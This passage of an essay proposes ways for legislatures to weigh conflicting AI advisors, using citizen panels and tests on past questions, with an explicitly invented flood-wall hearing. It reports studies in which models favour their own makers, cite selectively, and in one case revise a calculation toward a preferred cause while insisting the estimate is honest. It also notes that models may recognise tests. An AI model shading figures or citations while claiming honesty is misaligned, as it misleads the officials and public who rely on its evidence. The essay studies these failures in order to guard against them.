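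The advisors can also disagree and both be wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that on some open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, every model tested was wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have produced a right answer. When the same science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model was almost always right. Organisers should therefore ask each advisor for its own estimate of the flood, without offering options, and should let members vote for neither advisor.

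### Test scores instead of degrees

A developer can cite an AI advisor's scores on standard tests in place of a doctorate. These scores are a weak credential in a dispute about one river, because a model can do well on general science questions and still misjudge how new housing affects run-off. The panel also needs to know who marked the test. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another, it gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. A score from an AI marker therefore partly reflects agreement between models.

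It is unclear whether scores would sway members as the biochemist's career swayed the mock jurors who heard about PCBs. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same AI testimony and reporting a high score to one and a modest score to the other.

### Whose interests the advisor serves

A human witness may want to please an employer, while an AI advisor reflects choices made by its developer and the client who writes its instructions, either of whom may have a stake in the answer.

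In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more gently than other companies' models did. These four companies' scores ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI, on a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The newest models from the four companies were the least partial, but Finke and Casper warn that newer models may be better at recognising a test.

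An AI developer would have a stake in a hearing on AI regulation or data centres, but it has little to gain from the height of a flood wall, where the model's own values are a more likely source of bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and told them the answer would decide whether money went to a good cause or a bad one. In one run, an answer below 40 million would have helped the good cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly saying its estimate was honest. An advisor trained to put safety first could push a flood estimate above the top of the wall in the same way, and reading its reasoning might not reveal this.

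Selective citation is even harder to notice. Betley and colleagues asked for research papers that would help someone decide whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50 per cent of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic, and in 15 per cent when the current job was. Someone reading a single answer would have seen only a plausible list of papers.

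The researchers found this bias by changing only the company names in the question. To test its flood advisors the same way, a legislature could have staff submit the same file many times, naming the treasury as the client in half the runs and an insurers' association in the other half. If the average estimates differed, the client's name would be affecting the answer. The test wouldn't work on Hale, because she would remember her first answer and actually works for the council.

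Staff can also remove the AI advisors' names from their answers. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, two AI agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models and favoured some names over others. A general instruction to be fair removed the bias in only one agent. Both became unbiased when told to load only the questions and answers, without the names.

### Track records that members cannot see in conversation

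Talking to rival AI advisors may not be enough to show people which one is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants discussed several short reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was right every time or wrong every time. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without the correct answers, they followed the reliable assistant 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent.

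Panel members would be in the second position, since nobody can tell them during the hearing how high the 100-year flood will be. Each participant in these experiments had only five conversations, of up to five minutes each. A panel would have longer, but more time with a fluent advisor does not help its members learn which answers are right, so the organisers have to test both advisors on questions whose outcomes are already known.

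The greatest advantage of AI witnesses is that they can build a track record quickly. The flood jurors probably could not get Hale's old reports in a day, but an AI advisor can answer hundreds of past questions in an afternoon. However, Finke and Casper found noticeable differences between models from the same company, so the record of last year's version may not apply to its replacement. The legislature should test the exact version that will testify, with the same instructions and documents.

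### The same hearing, three times

The following example and all its figures are invented. A legislature must choose between raising a city's flood wall and restoring the marshes upstream. Advisor A expects a 100-year flood to flow over the present wall and recommends raising it. Advisor B expects the wall to hold and recommends restoring the marshes, which would also bring back wildlife but take up farmland. The legislature first separates the dispute into different kinds of questions.

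| Part of the dispute | Kind of question | How the legislature handles it |
|---|---|---|
| How high has the river risen in each of the past 60 years? | Checkable fact | Staff look it up before the hearing |
| Would a 100-year flood overtop the present wall? | Forecast | Panels question both advisors, and staff test both on past questions |
| How much would the marshes lower the water? | Forecast about cause and effect | The same, with a human hydrologist on call |
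| Who should bear the remaining risk, and is the farmland worth giving up? | Values | Members decide after the advisors describe the consequences |

A lottery selects 45 people, and the organisers divide them at random into three panels of 15. Each panel questions fresh copies of the same two advisors, which have no memory of the other sessions. Human witnesses would tire, remember earlier questions and improve their answers from one session to the next.

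Advisor A goes first in one panel and Advisor B in another. The third panel receives both statements together, side by side. The order may matter. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated moral dilemmas and questions of opinion before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whichever spoke second, perhaps because nobody could reply to the last word. People may not share this bias, but guarding against it takes almost no extra effort.

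Members vote privately on the forecast after the testimony and before they talk to one another. In this example, 7 of 15 members side with Advisor A in the hearing where A spoke first, 11 of 15 where B spoke first, and 9 of 15 where the two statements arrived together, for a total of 27 of 45. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 7 and 11 about a quarter of the time, so the organisers can't conclude that the order changed any votes. But if the legislature had held only the hearing where A spoke first, it would have reported a majority for B.

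The members then discuss the dispute and vote again. The legislature should rely on the first vote for the forecast, because discussion after AI debates has made people more confident without making them more accurate. It should use the second vote for the last row of the table, because members need to hear from people who would lose farmland or live behind the wall.

Because all three panels hear the same two advisors, their combined majority should count as one verdict, not three.

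### Adding past questions

Staff therefore test the advisors as well. They take old readings from other rivers, cut each series off at a past date, and ask the advisors whether the water rose above a stated level in the next ten years.

Twenty questions would be too few to measure an advisor's accuracy. An advisor that gets 14 right has scored 70 per cent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 86 per cent, so it might be no better than a coin toss. If it gets 140 right out of 200, the range narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent. Even that range is somewhat too narrow, because one storm can flood many neighbouring rivers, so questions about them provide less information than the same number about unrelated rivers.

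The questions on which the advisors disagree are the most useful, because they resemble the dispute before the panel. Suppose A gets 140 questions right and B gets 124. They disagree on 40 questions, and A is right on 28 of these and B on 12. A is therefore right in 70 per cent of their disagreements, with a plausible range of about 55 to 82 per cent. If staff had asked only 20 questions, the advisors might have disagreed on four, with A right on three. Two equally good advisors would split four disagreements at least that unevenly more than half the time.

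The legislature can combine this record with the panels' verdict. Suppose the panels' combined majority is right 65 per cent of the time in disputes like this one, a rate between those of Carro's and Rahman's judges after AI debates. Suppose also that the panels vote without seeing the record, so their verdict adds information to it.

| Chance that A is right, from past questions | If the panels side with A | If the panels side with B |
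|---|---|---|
| 55% | 69% | 40% |
| 70% | 81% | 56% |
| 82% | 89% | 71% |

With the middle figure, A's forecast is still more likely to be right even if the panels reject it. Their verdict would change which forecast to choose only if A's record were near the bottom of its range. A verdict for B would still be useful, because it would bring the odds close to even and give the legislature a good reason to pay for a human hydrologist. The forecast also does not settle the policy, since a member who thinks a flooded city far worse than an unnecessary wall might favour raising the wall even at 40 per cent.

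All of this depends on the past questions being as hard as the real one. They may be easier because the answers are already in the models' training data. A model trained last year was probably trained on news reports of floods from ten years ago, and may identify a river from its readings. Staff can remove names and dates, but this will not always hide a famous flood. If the advisor can search the web, a later page may also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to dates before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The search still returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of what happened that day.

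Hindsight also affects which questions people think to ask. The same paper points out that reporters write little about a company after it closes, so someone who builds questions from later news will probably leave it out. Flood questions could have a similar gap. If a flood washed a gauge away, there may be no reading for the worst day, and staff may drop that river from the test. The advisors would then be tested on too few of the extreme floods that matter most for the wall.

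The safest test uses outcomes that nobody knows yet. Both advisors could record forecasts for 200 gauges before winter, and staff could score them in spring. But most of these forecasts would concern ordinary high water, and a model that predicts that well may still fail on a once-in-a-century flood.

### Cost, speed and who answers for the decision

Panel members' time costs much more than AI testimony. Paying 45 people £150 a day for three days would cost the legislature £20,250, before room hire and facilitators. At the response rates usual in Canada and Australia, it would also have to post more than 10,000 letters to recruit them. A large public works project could justify this expense, but a legislature that consults AI advisors every day cannot convene three panels for each disagreement.

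The legislature could start with the cheaper steps. Staff can look up the checkable facts, swap the client's name and run the past questions within days. Many disagreements will probably end there, because one advisor turns out to have misread a document or to have a much worse record. For those that remain, the legislature can use the table to test whether a panel is worth its cost. If it would accept A's forecast whatever the panels decided, it should not pay them to judge the forecast, though it may still want their view on the farmland.

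A standing panel that served for a year would be quicker, since the organisers would have to recruit only once. Speed matters because if recruitment takes three months, the developer may have replaced the advisor by the time the panel meets, and staff will have to repeat the tests. Members of a standing panel would also learn how the advisors tend to fail, particularly if staff told them the outcomes of earlier disputes. But lobbyists and developers would have a year to cultivate them, a smaller version of the danger critics saw in Guerrero's three-year terms.

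An AI advisor has no job, licence or standing among colleagues to lose if it gives bad evidence. The Scottish witnesses complained that even people faced no consequences for doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who build and deploy the systems. Those people therefore need to be identifiable. The developer should answer for known faults that it failed to disclose, and a named official should answer for the choice of advisor, its instructions and the documents it received. These choices matter as much as a witness list, since changing the instructions alone cut one model's accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent. The legislature should publish them with the full transcripts so that critics can rerun the hearing with different instructions.

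The legislature has to answer for the wall. A politician could easily point to the two advisors, three panels and table of probabilities and claim that somebody else had made the decision. Dahl wanted decision-makers to explain themselves when they departed from his minipopulus. With AI advisors, legislators should also have to do so when they follow the panel, by stating which forecast they relied on, how likely they thought it was to be wrong, and why they accepted that risk.
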